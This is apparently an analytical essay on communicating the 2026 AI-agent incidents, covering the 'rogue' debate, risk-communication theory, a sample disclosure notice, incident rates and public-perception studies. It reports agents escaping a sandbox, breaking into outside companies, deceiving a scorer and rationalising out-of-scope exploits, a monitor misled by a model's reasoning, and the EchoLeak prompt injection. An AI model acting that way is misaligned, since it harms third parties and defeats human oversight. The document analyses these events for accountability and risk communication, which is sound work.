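The accountability argument is weakest when it rests on the claim that the agents merely followed orders. On the day of OpenAI's admission, a security analyst made that claim in the title of an essay, *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* (Mogull, 2026). In Live Science, Oli Buckley compared the models to a dog that goes to fetch a ball in the park because its owner left the garden gate open, and argued that nobody would say the dog had gone rogue.

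Both men were writing before the August reports, which showed that some agents knew they were going beyond their instructions. One agent wrote, in a message Salvaggio quotes, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it," and concluded that it should continue. Buckley's dog, by contrast, did not know that the park was forbidden. Anthropic's September assessment likewise found misaligned behaviour in the company's own cases, abandoning an earlier, more favourable explanation that a company looking for an excuse would have had little reason to give up.

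Nguyen and colleagues reply that a model's outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". This is a reasonable claim about responsibility, since OpenAI trained the models and set up the test, but it doesn't help anyone predict what a model will do next. A business deciding whether to give an agent access to its email needs to know how the agent behaves when an instruction would keep it from reaching its goal, whoever is to blame. *On the Loose* (2026), from the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), used "gone rogue" for an AI that acts without the knowledge or approval of any human. In that sense the word is accurate and doesn't imply inner rebellion, a point close to Haggstrom's.

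Khlaaf is very probably right that better isolation would have stopped the July attack. But Toner (2026), who used to sit on OpenAI's board, wrote in Fortune that the best scientists and engineers still did not know how to prevent such an incident. Both can be right if Khlaaf is talking about isolation and Toner about the models' tendency to look for ways around it. A company can disconnect a hacking test from the internet, but not a product that customers buy to send email and browse the web.

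It is also misleading to describe every barrier that a model gets past as an open door. Klonick ended her article by saying that the models escaped because "someone left the door open", although she had earlier mentioned the previously unknown flaw that let them out. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* repeated a similar remark about a front door by Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University. His remark fits the cases he was discussing, in which the models entered accounts on other services with login details they had found exposed, but it fits the escape from the sandbox less well.

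Several people who emphasise the models' behaviour blame the company just as firmly. Mowshowitz called OpenAI's supervision a colossal failure "on top of the misalignment". Newton wrote in Platformer that the company had left its models unattended for days and did not fully control them. Hobbhahn, who had defended the word "rogue", told Scientific American that whoever builds an AI has "to be able to contain it".

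An older case shows that the two judgements are compatible. *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) compares the summer's agents with a program that Robert Morris, a graduate student, released in November 1988. It copied itself from computer to computer far more aggressively than he had planned, and within a day it had infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time. A court convicted Morris even though the program had no mind and he had lost control of it. The people who ran the networks also set up a permanent emergency response team.

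## The view that disclosures should report evidence in a fixed form

Haggstrom and Khlaaf drew different lessons from the July attack, but each wanted readers to adopt a particular attitude, either wariness of the machines or anger at the company. People who study and practise risk communication instead judge a message by whether its audience can use it to work out how serious a danger is and what to do about it. On this view, a disclosure should not try to raise or lower alarm, and a simple way to hold companies to that is to make them answer the same questions every time.

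### Hazard and outrage

Peter Sandman, a consultant who has trained both mining companies and environmental regulators, separates a risk's hazard (how much harm it is likely to do) from its outrage (how upset it is likely to make people). In PR News' *Risk Communication Formula*, he puts the correlation between the two at about 0.2. Squaring that gives 0.04, so hazard would account for only about 4% of the variation in outrage.

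Sandman argues that the communicator's task depends on both the level of hazard and how upset people are. When hazard is high and people are calm, the task is to alert them, which he calls precaution advocacy. When hazard is low and people are upset, the task is to reassure them, which he calls outrage management. When both are high, people need help coping with a real danger, and when both are moderate, a conversation is enough.

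Much of the disagreement over AI incidents is about which of these situations we are in. Patel and Marcus write as if the hazard were high and the public too calm, while an expert who insists that the models did not go rogue is often trying to reassure people. Choosing the right task requires knowing how large the hazard is, and experts dispute this for AI agents. Reporting the evidence is a sensible default when we can't tell whether the public is too worried or not worried enough.

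The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses Sandman's distinction in *CERC* (2018), its manual for people who speak to the public in an emergency. The manual's stated aim is to keep outrage in proportion to hazard, so that people act "according to the actual danger they face". It has six principles: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect.

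Speed can conflict with accuracy. The CDC advises speed because people often come to prefer the source they heard first, but this also makes an early mistake more damaging, as Anthropic found with its July explanation of its models' behaviour. According to the manual, an incomplete statement can still be accurate if it includes what the organisation doesn't know and what it is doing to find out. The CDC's checklist *Basic tenets of emergency risk communication* adds that officials should not over-reassure, should warn people of expected bad news, and should be "regretful, not defensive". Anthropic's July list of ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's was rather defensive by that standard.

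The CDC wrote this advice mainly for health officials, who seldom caused the hurricane or epidemic they are describing. A company that discloses its own incident has more to gain from shading the account, so it needs stricter rules. Blastland and colleagues proposed a suitable set in 2020, the "five rules for evidence communication", which Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, summarise and test:

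- inform people instead of persuading them;
- offer balance, but not false balance, so that benefits and costs both appear with the weight of evidence behind them;
- disclose uncertainties;
- state how good the evidence is;
- inoculate against misinformation, by correcting likely misunderstandings in advance.

The UK AI Security Institute followed the last rule in August when it stressed that no agent had escaped from a sandbox. The rule against persuasion seems to clash with the CDC's wish to promote action. *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies* proposes that authorities try to steer behaviour only if they are confident that the advantages outweigh the disadvantages and that most well-informed people would agree with their reasons. This test would clearly allow Hugging Face's advice to replace access tokens, which takes a few minutes and could prevent a theft, but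 not a company's opinion on how frightened people should be of AI agents.

### What a notice would contain

A public notice based on these principles would answer seven questions:

- What happened, and was it in a test or in ordinary use?
- What harm did it do?
- Who is affected, including people who never used the model?
- What can readers do?
- What has the company confirmed, what is only its assessment, and what does it not know?
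- How many cases did it search, by what method, and how many incidents did it find?
- When will it publish the next update?

Official templates already cover much of this. Sidhu and colleagues compare those of the European Commission, the OECD and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In covering who was affected, the Commission focuses narrowly on users, while the OECD lists a broader range of groups. The OECD's list is a better basis for a notice because the teacher whose chemistry wiki OpenAI's agents edited was not a user of those agents.

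On causes, though, the Commission's approach is better. The Commission first asks only what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and leaves the definite answer to a final report. The OECD and CSET want detailed categories from the start. A company that has to choose a category within days may well choose the wrong one, as Anthropic in effect did when it judged its failure to be mainly operational.

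Separating what a company has confirmed from what it infers is also harder than it sounds. Anthropic wrote in July that Claude "believed everything it initially encountered was part of the simulation". The company had observed the model writing this in its reasoning, and inferred the belief. Separate fields would have put the model's written words under "confirmed" and the belief under "assessed", so readers would have known which part might change. Ezell and colleagues are similarly careful when they sort an agent's errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. They use these terms as labels for behaviour and don't assume that the agent has a human-like mind.

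Ezell and colleagues also say that a report on an incident involving an agent should identify the exact model and version and link to any published documentation. It should describe each tool the agent had, including what the tool let the agent do, which data or services it gave access to, and whether it required a password or key. It should include the relevant parts of the activity log with private details removed. Developers should keep the full log for investigators, along with a record of recent changes to the model.

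They illustrate the need with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. But the public advisories left out the information that would show why Copilot had followed the instructions, so outsiders could not judge whether the fix was adequate.

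Most of this detail is for specialists. The public mainly needs to know which model was involved, whether customers can use it, what it had access to and what its instructions were.

Disclosures should offer readers a choice of responses. The CDC's checklist advises giving people a minimum response, a maximum response and a recommended one in between, because people differ in how worried they are and having something to do restores a sense of control. For Hugging Face's users, the minimum might have been to check recent activity. The recommended response might have been to replace their tokens as well, and the maximum might have been to also replace every other password stored in the same place.

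Some readers will also know things the company doesn't. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A notice should therefore include an address for reports and enough detail, such as dates and website names, for readers to recognise their own problem.

### Two rates for the same behaviour

Anthropic's July search found six break-ins in 141,006 test runs, or one in 23,501. Four of those six runs were attempts at the same exercise and attacked the same company. Counting those four as one incident gives three incidents, or one per 47,002 runs.

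In its September simulation of the faulty conditions, Anthropic gave models a hacking exercise on a realistic imitation of the internet, with the only solution outside the permitted scope. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82% of the time. The figure was 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5, 22% for Opus 4.7 and 12% for Sonnet 5.

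The rate for Mythos 5 is roughly 19,000 times as high as one in 23,501, but the two figures don't conflict. One in 23,501 is how often a run ended in a break-in, among all the runs in which a model might have reached the internet. In many of those runs, the model may never have found an open connection or had any reason to look for one. The 82% is how often Mythos 5 did something seriously harmful once it had an impossible task and a way around its limits. The two kinds of rate are connected by a multiplication:

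share of all runs that end in harm = share of runs with the faulty conditions × share of those runs in which the model does harm

A low overall rate can therefore come from well-behaved models or from conditions that rarely occur. If models did harm in 22% to 82% of runs with the faulty conditions, six harmful runs would imply that only about 7 to 27 of the 141,006 runs had those conditions. If they did harm in 1% of such runs, about 600 runs would have had them. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which estimate is closer to the truth, and a reader who saw only "one in 23,501" might wrongly credit the models with restraint.

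The 82% is probably too high, because an automated auditor ran the simulation and actively tried to draw out bad behaviour. Another weakness is that the models took severely harmful actions only when they had correctly concluded that at least some of what they were dealing with was fake. Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use, so neither figure gives the chance that a customer's agent will do harm. An organisation that wants to know how often Anthropic's tests have affected outside systems needs the overall rate, while the rate under bad conditions is more useful to a business deciding what an agent may access.

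The September assessment also includes a finding that could help such a business. Researchers restarted Opus 4.7 from points during its attack, and in about 69% of the restarts it took some action on the real company's system. A banner saying access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Stronger evidence that the company was real made almost no difference.

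The example notice below uses Anthropic's published facts as of September 9. Only the date of the next update is invented.

| | |
|---|---|
| What happened | During tests of hacking skill, four Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up gave them some. |
| Harm | One model downloaded a company's user data and deleted records. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. |
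| Who is affected | The organisations that the models entered, all of which Anthropic has notified, and the users of one company's web application, whose email addresses a model downloaded. |
| What you can do | If you use an agent, tell it explicitly which systems are off limits. Remove any access that it doesn't need, because it may not obey. |
| Confirmed | The break-ins, and the fault that made them possible. |
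| Assessed | The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. |
| Not known | Why Mythos 5 behaved worse than other models, and how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. |
| How often | A search of 141,006 test runs found six break-ins, or one in 23,501. Anthropic later found a seventh in runs that the search had missed. In a simulation of the faulty conditions, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The low figure is how often break-ins happened in these tests. The high one is how often this model does harm when a task is impossible and it has a way around its limits. |
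| Next update | November 4, even if the outside review by METR is unfinished. |

### Severity scales

A notice could also include a grade. The best-known example is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed in 1990. According to the IAEA's leaflet *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*, events that don't matter for safety are Level 0. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" (an anomaly, an incident and a serious incident), and Levels 4 to 7 are "accidents" (an accident with local consequences, an accident with wider consequences, a serious accident and a major accident).

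Each step up the scale is about a tenfold increase in severity, so a Level 7 accident is roughly a million times as severe as a Level 1 anomaly. Officials consider the effects on people and the environment, on radiological barriers and controls, and on what the IAEA calls "defence in depth", the layers of protection that back each other up. Because they count damage to those layers, they can rate an event that hurt nobody. An AI scale would need to do the same to cover near misses.

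The rating of the Fukushima accident shows how people can misread a grade. Japan at first rated three of the plant's reactors separately at Level 5. On April 12, 2011, it provisionally rated the events at the plant as a whole at Level 7. Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) explained that the reason was new data on the radiation already released, not a change at the plant. But two steps on the scale mean a hundredfold difference, so someone following the news could easily have thought that the accident had become far worse.

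The new rating also placed Fukushima alongside Chernobyl, the only other accident at Level 7. Japan's economy ministry (METI) estimated in *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011) that Fukushima had released about 10% as much radioactive material as Chernobyl. Lower on the scale, a tenfold difference in severity would put two events one level apart, but Level 7 is the highest. An official quoted in UN News' *Recent nuclear accident on par with Chernobyl, Japanese officials tell UN agency* (2011) stressed that the accidents were very different. At Chernobyl, a reactor exploded while running, and the fire that followed carried radioactivity high into the atmosphere.

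INES has a procedure for early ratings that AI companies could copy. According to Foro Nuclear's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, a country that lacks details can publish a provisional rating, then a definitive one with an explanation of any difference.

Sidhu and colleagues found no standard way of classifying AI incidents. The templates they compared are all meant to quantify severity, but on different dimensions. CSET's template, for instance, includes how often a harm occurs and whether anyone can put it right.

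In September, Anthropic made its own small scale, a table that rates each model's behaviour from green to red. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 two reds, for ignoring strong evidence that its surroundings were real and for acting as though this didn't matter. Opus 4.7 got one green and two yellows, but in July Anthropic had said the Opus 4.7 attack had the most serious impact of the three incidents it knew about at the time. The worst behaviour and the most serious impact came from different models, so a single grade would have hidden one or the other.

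An AI scale therefore needs at least two grades, one for harm and one for behaviour. Readers would also have to distinguish both from ratings of a model's ability. For example, OpenAI was rating what Astra could do, not what it had done, when it concluded that the model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents, meaning those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues say these reports are due within 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the rest.

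California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of the most advanced models. Besides a model's deception of its developer, which need not have caused any harm, it covers three kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if this results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.

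The developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act now follows California's definition, but an earlier version would have tied incidents to much larger harms, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage.

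Most of the summer's incidents seem to fall outside these definitions. Nobody died or was injured. The download of personal data might count in Europe as a breach of fundamental rights obligations, but a company could dispute that. OpenAI's agents did use deception, but Wijk and colleagues found that it was aimed at an automatic scorer. California's definition requires deception to materially increase catastrophic risk, and it is debatable whether this did. Even an agent that copied its own weights to an outside server would not trigger California's clause on weights unless somebody was hurt, though the clause on deception might apply.

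Even when an incident qualifies, Sidhu and colleagues describe a duty to inform officials but not the public, so companies could leave nearly everything in the model notice unpublished. Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators could release part of the data on an incident or publish regular reports on trends. Two CSET researchers, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, want compulsory reporting of all incidents and near misses. That would fill the gap in the legal definitions but create much more work for companies and the officials who read the reports.

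### Objections to a fixed form

A company that fills in a form still controls the facts it reports. Its count of incidents, for example, depends heavily on how it searched. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, in which a Claude model reviews records of other models' work, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The system flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the statement in Mythos 5's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning, the system flagged about 50%. A company using the weaker method could honestly report that it had checked every run and found nothing, so a notice should include the search method along with the count.

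A fixed form helps only readers who can check the answers. The mathematics magazine Plus quotes the statistician David Spiegelhalter on "intelligent transparency", the philosopher Onora O'Neill's term for openness that lets people assess information as well as obtain it. Anthropic met that standard for one incident when it published the Mythos 5 transcript. It withheld the other transcripts in July to protect the victims, which is a fair reason but leaves the public dependent on METR's review. A form also can't reveal incidents that a company leaves out. Someone outside the company needs access to its logs to find those.

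A second complaint is that a single figure or official account hides disagreement among experts. Risk communicators are divided about this. The CDC lists mixed messages from several experts among its pitfalls, and in its checklist it blames these messages for panic. Sandman disagrees with the usual advice to "speak with one voice" and explains why in a column that appears in AIHA's *Effective Communication About Risk to People*.

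Sandman has the better case on explaining AI incidents, because experts do disagree and critics will publish the disagreement anyway. A notice could include a line on what METR or another outside reviewer thinks and what evidence would settle the matter. The CDC's worry applies more to instructions, because conflicting advice would leave people unsure what to do. Experts who disagree about whether a model was reckless can still agree that people should replace their tokens.

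The most practical worry is that nobody will read plain notices. Kerr and colleagues found that people rated a balanced text about vaccines as slightly more effort to read than a persuasive one, partly because it was longer. When they tested texts about nuclear power, the persuasive version won more support even though readers trusted it less. A vivid account of an AI incident could likewise have more influence than a dull one that people trust more.

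Putting the event, the harm and the advice first would partly solve this, because readers who stop after a few lines would still have what they most need. Companies should also contact victims directly, as Anthropic did, instead of relying on a public post. Many other people will hear about the notice only through journalists, who could take an accurate headline from its first lines.

Sandman's own scheme still poses a problem, because he thinks a bored public facing a high hazard needs someone to alert it, and a neutral form won't do that. Campaigners can, and a form need not get in their way. With the form, a reader who saw Marcus's "toll" of tens of thousands could look up how many of those episodes had caused any harm.

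## Which features of an incident, and which words, alarm people

If Sandman is right, hazard accounts for only about 4% of the variation in outrage. Psychologists have studied other causes of outrage since the 1970s, and their results explain fairly well why a small accident can frighten people more than a large one. There is much less evidence on wording, and it is newer.

### How ratings became "dread" and "unfamiliarity"

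In 1969 Chauncey Starr used economic data to estimate how much risk people accept. He concluded that they tolerate risks from voluntary activities, such as skiing, about 1,000 times as high as those from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives, that bring the same benefit. His method assumed that society had found roughly the right balance between risk and benefit by trial and error. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues avoided that assumption by asking people directly.

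In a 1978 study, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The researchers also studied nine characteristics of each hazard, including whether people run the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how familiar it is, whether it could kill many people at once and whether it fills them with dread. Experts, students and other groups who rated the 30 hazards gave quite similar answers. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale.

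Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, explain how such ratings reduce to something simpler. Many of them go together. Hazards that people call voluntary also tend to seem controllable and well known, and hazards that seem to threaten future generations also tend to seem catastrophic. Factor analysis, a statistical method, looks for a small number of underlying scores that would produce these correlations. It treats each rating roughly as a weighted sum:

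rating of a hazard on one characteristic = (weight A × its dread score) + (weight B × its unfamiliarity score) + remainder

Two scores for each hazard, weighted differently for each characteristic, can capture most of the information in its nine ratings. One score reflects how much dread the hazard evokes, and the other reflects how poorly understood people think it is. Several studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed.

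Dread was the most useful of these for predicting what laypeople wanted. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier they thought it was, and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce the risk. Experts' judgements of risk mostly followed the number of deaths in a typical year. Laypeople estimated those deaths reasonably well when asked, but they considered more than deaths when judging risk. Some arguments between experts and the public are therefore about what "risk" means, and better information about death rates won't end them.

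The method relies on averages, which hide differences in how individuals weigh the factors. The researchers also chose the characteristics in advance, and people do not always sort hazards by them. Slovic and colleagues describe work by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, who asked people how similar various hazards were. People grouped homicide with war and terrorism, although its ratings on the standard characteristics were very different from theirs. Johnson and Tversky thought that such resemblances might predict how people respond to new dangers. After someone poisoned Tylenol, a painkiller, people seemed to become afraid of other over-the-counter drugs but not of foods that would have been just as easy to tamper with. If AI agents remind people of robots in films, that resemblance may affect people's fears as much as any property of the agents does.

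### What an accident tells people about the next one

The number of people an accident kills does not always predict how strongly society will react. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania caused no immediate deaths, yet it transformed the American nuclear industry. Some analysts have tried to predict the reaction from the number of deaths. A common formula puts the social cost of an accident with N deaths at N^a, with a greater than 1, so that one large accident counts for more than many small ones. If a is 1.5, for example, a single accident that kills 100 people has a cost of 1,000, ten times the cost of 100 accidents that kill one person each. For an accident with no deaths, the formula gives a cost of zero, whatever the value of a.

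The formula leaves out signal value, the extent to which people see an event as a sign of worse to come. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, take the idea from Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987). In their example, a train wreck that kills many people may cause little public disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people think they understand trains. But a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause great concern if people conclude that nobody understands or controls the technology.

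Kasperson and colleagues list events that might carry such a signal and the message people might take from each. If chemicals spread beyond a waste site, people may conclude that the managers are not in control. If an official resigns on grounds of conscience, people may infer that the managers are hiding something. If a regulator says that a contaminant poses very little risk compared with other things, people may conclude that the regulator doesn't care about them. Each event has a close parallel in the AI incidents of 2026, from agents leaving a sandbox to a former OpenAI employee's criticism of the industry's controls. A disclosure may also sound dismissive if it gives a figure such as "one in 23,501", even an accurate one, without describing the harm.

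Alarm that is out of proportion to an incident's damage is not necessarily a mistake, because people may be reacting to its signal value, or what it has taught them. The July intrusion surprised even specialists such as Cotra, so laypeople had good reason to learn something from it too. The 2025 blackmail test deserved a weaker reaction than many people gave it, because its designers had left the model only two options.

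Kasperson and colleagues describe how signals about a risk change as they pass through society. Scientists, companies, journalists, campaigners and friends each receive information, drop some of it, interpret the rest and pass it on. Each can strengthen or weaken the signal, which the researchers call social amplification or attenuation. The effect depends on how much information there is, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolizes. Heavy coverage can raise concern even when each story is accurate, partly because it reminds people of earlier failures. Disputes between experts also tend to raise concern, because they suggest that nobody really understands the danger. The argument over whether OpenAI's agents "went rogue" may therefore have alarmed some people whichever side they found more convincing.

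The consequences can then spread to parties uninvolved in the original event. When the Swiss authorities recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, a soft cheese, French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, fell by more than 25%. Amplification can also increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators shut down and restarted nuclear plants more often for safety checks, although shutdown and startup are the riskiest parts of running one. Attenuation can be just as harmful. The public took little interest in smoking, radon in homes or driving without a seat belt, all of which killed far more people.

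Kasperson and colleagues called this a "fledgling conceptual framework" and did not claim it could predict which events would cause an outcry. Reactions are easy to explain after the fact by pointing to volume or symbolism. They also denied that there is any "true" risk for society to distort. This goes too far, at least for AI incidents, because whether the intruders tampered with Hugging Face's public models does not depend on what anyone thinks.

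### Harm that looks deliberate

An event also seems worse when it is intentional. In 2013 the psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske published experiments in which people judged intended harm to be worse than identical unintended harm. The effect appeared in both general impressions and estimates of financial damage, and it remained when people had an incentive to be accurate. Ames and Fiske traced it to a wish to blame somebody.

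Those experiments were about human wrongdoing. If people react to AI agents the same way, a report that a model "intentionally" did something might lead readers to overestimate the damage, even if it states the damage correctly. Anthropic's 2025 description of models that "intentionally choose harmful actions" could then have this effect. The same reaction could also help explain why so many people heard about Replit's deleted database, since readers could easily take the agent's false statement about recovering the data for a lie.

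### The features applied to two incidents

The July intrusion at Hugging Face was exotic and did limited direct harm. Ezell and colleagues mention a mundane failure with an obvious loss, in which an agent made unintended changes to its user's computer and left it unusable. The table applies the researchers' features to both incidents. It isn't a finding, because it doesn't rest on ratings from members of the public.

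| Feature | Agents break into Hugging Face | Agent disables its user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | No. The victim had no part in the test | Yes. The user gave the agent access |
| Controllable | Apparently not. OpenAI did not stop the agents for days | Largely. The user could have limited the agent's access |
| Potential for catastrophe | High, if similar agents attacked a hospital or a bank | Low. The damage stopped at one machine |
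| Understood | Poorly. Experts disagreed about the cause | Fairly well. Software has always broken computers |
| Seemingly deliberate | Yes. The agents planned the attack | No |
| Direct harm | Agents read some internal data and credentials | The user lost the use of a computer |
| Likely signal | AI can escape its makers | Be careful what you install |

The theory predicts that the first incident would alarm people far more than the second, and the amount of coverage each received fits that prediction. But the second incident is the more useful warning for most people, because many now let an agent use their computer and very few run a company that AI agents might attack.

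The features that alarm people can also change as a story develops. While readers could assume that a criminal had sent the agents, the attack was a familiar danger. After OpenAI's admission, the damage was the same, but the event seemed less familiar and harder to control.

### What surveys of AI risk have measured

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) used the psychometric approach to compare 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. The survey had 71 short scenarios about the future of AI, ranging from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value.

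The experts rated the scenarios as more likely, less risky, more beneficial and more positive overall than the public did. They also gave less weight to risk, relative to benefit, when judging a scenario's value. The two groups largely agreed about some subjects, such as medical diagnosis and criminals' use of AI, but differed more over whether AI should decide legal cases or make political decisions.

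The gap reflects more than a difference in knowledge. The experts know more about the technology, but they also work on it and may benefit from it more than other people do. Greater concern about AI judges may reflect a view about who should hold power, and computer scientists have no special authority on that question. Some of the most alarmed people in the debate over the summer's incidents work at AI companies, so the experts in this survey did not speak for everyone who knows the subject well.

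The earlier *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) analysed the answers of 1,100 Germans to the same 71 scenarios, and the two public samples probably overlap. Benefit predicted the value people gave a scenario more strongly than risk did. If a scenario seemed riskier by one standard deviation, its value fell by 0.504 standard deviations, while an equal rise in benefit raised its value by 0.710. Together, risk and benefit explained 96.4% of the differences in value between scenarios. That figure is so high partly because it is based on averages for each scenario, which smooth out disagreements between individuals.

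People's estimates of how likely a scenario was had no significant relation to the value they gave it. This is some reason to doubt that reporting how often incidents happen will calm readers, although people were estimating whether a development would happen within a decade, not whether an agent would do harm on a given day. A rate may still correct what people believe about an incident without changing how they feel about AI. Benefit also had the larger weight, and incident reports seldom have any benefit to mention.

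Both surveys measured broad attitudes to possible futures. Neither described a real incident or asked about dread or unfamiliarity, so the original two factors remain largely untested for AI agents.

### Hou and colleagues' test of human-like language

Critics believe that phrases such as "the model thinks" mislead the public about what AI is. Betty Li Hou and three colleagues tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, using 815 US participants without a background in computer science. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right.

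Four groups read neutral explanatory articles. Two groups read about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two about recommendation systems, such as the ones that suggest films on Netflix. For each technology, one group's version described it in human-like terms and the other's gave the same content in plain terms. For example, the human-like version used "how they think and make the decisions they do" where the plain one used "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group of 97 people read unedited excerpts from three articles about the dangers of AI, including Anthropic's account of the blackmail test.

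Hou and colleagues measured the change in each person's answers and compared the average change between versions. They judged the results with Bayes factors, which divide the probability of the data under one hypothesis by their probability under another. A factor of 7 in favour of no effect means the data are seven times as likely if wording makes no difference as if it makes some. A reader who began by thinking the two equally likely should then put the chance of no effect at 7 in 8, or about 88%. The researchers treated factors below 3 as inconclusive, those above 3 as moderate evidence and those above 10 as strong.

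The table gives five of the thirteen outcomes, the first three on five-point scales. For responsibility, people ranked the user, the developer and the AI from 1 (most responsible) to 3, so a negative number means more responsibility. The wording effects combine both technologies and come from the published averages.

| Outcome | Effect of human-like wording | Bayes factor | Change after the danger text | Bayes factor |
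|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about losing control of AI | +0.03 | 7.1 for no effect | −0.14 | Inconclusive |
| Confidence in safety testing | −0.03 | 8.0 for no effect | −0.32 | 36.9 for a change |
| Positive view of AI's effect on society | +0.03 | 8.2 for no effect | −0.40 | 147,324 for a change |
| Rank of the AI itself in responsibility | −0.01 | 7.3 for no effect | −0.07 | Inconclusive |
| Rank of the developer in responsibility | +0.02 | 6.4 for no effect | +0.05 | 3.3 for no change |

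On twelve of the thirteen outcomes, the evidence favoured no effect of wording, by factors of 3.8 to 9.2. The result was inconclusive for the other, a question about whether AI will match human teachers. Reading about danger, however, clearly made people less positive about AI and less confident in testing it. This rules out the simplest explanation for the null result, that nobody changes their mind about AI in half an hour.

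The table seems to show, oddly, that people became slightly less concerned about losing control of AI after reading about its dangers. This is probably because the questions before and after were different. The first set used fairly mild statements, such as that AI can influence opinions, while the second asked whether humans might become unable to turn AI off. Agreement fell in all five groups, but it fell least in the group that read about danger, so that group may well have become more worried even though a before-and-after comparison couldn't show it. Comparing the groups also strengthens the finding about safety testing, since confidence fell only in the group that read about danger and rose in the other four.

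The danger text may also have led people to use more human-like language when asked to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor they report, 2.67, is inconclusive by their own standard.

### Why "rogue" is a different case

These results count against a broad claim that human-like language distorts public opinion about AI. Critics of the word "rogue" have a narrower complaint, and several features of the experiment limit how well it tests that complaint.

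Hou and colleagues were careful to change the style of the articles without changing their content. The word "rogue" changes both, because it implies that something disobeyed and may be dangerous. That is closer to the content of their danger text, which did have an effect. The danger text also contained plenty of human-like language, and because there was only one version of it, we can't tell whether a plainer account of the same dangers would have had as much effect.

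The articles also didn't describe an incident. The questions about responsibility covered cases such as a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours, with a human user present in each. Khlaaf is complaining about a company that tests its own agents and then describes what they did. A word could affect blame for a break-in even if it has no effect on blame for a wrong answer.

The participants read several pages and passed a test on them, but many people see only a headline about an AI incident. A single word can matter much more in an eight-word headline than in several pages of text.

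The evidence for no effect is weaker for language models alone than the combined results suggest. On loss of control, the factor for language models was 1.9 in favour of no effect, which is inconclusive. It dropped to 1.1 when the researchers assumed that any effect would be half as large, so the data could hardly distinguish a small effect from none. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that small effects might exist and might build up in people who meet such language every day.

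### The Hugging Face story in focus groups

The research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), describes two rounds of tests, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20.

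The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason people should worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Engagious, this had a "sizable persuasive effect", and listeners who might have dismissed future risks as scaremongering now found them plausible. Most listeners had not heard about the intrusion before, and many were horrified.

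We would expect this from signal value. An executive's warning is a prediction by someone with a stake in the matter, while the intrusion had actually happened. Conservatives who distrusted the executives could believe the intrusion had happened without trusting them, although most of what people knew about it came from Altman's company.

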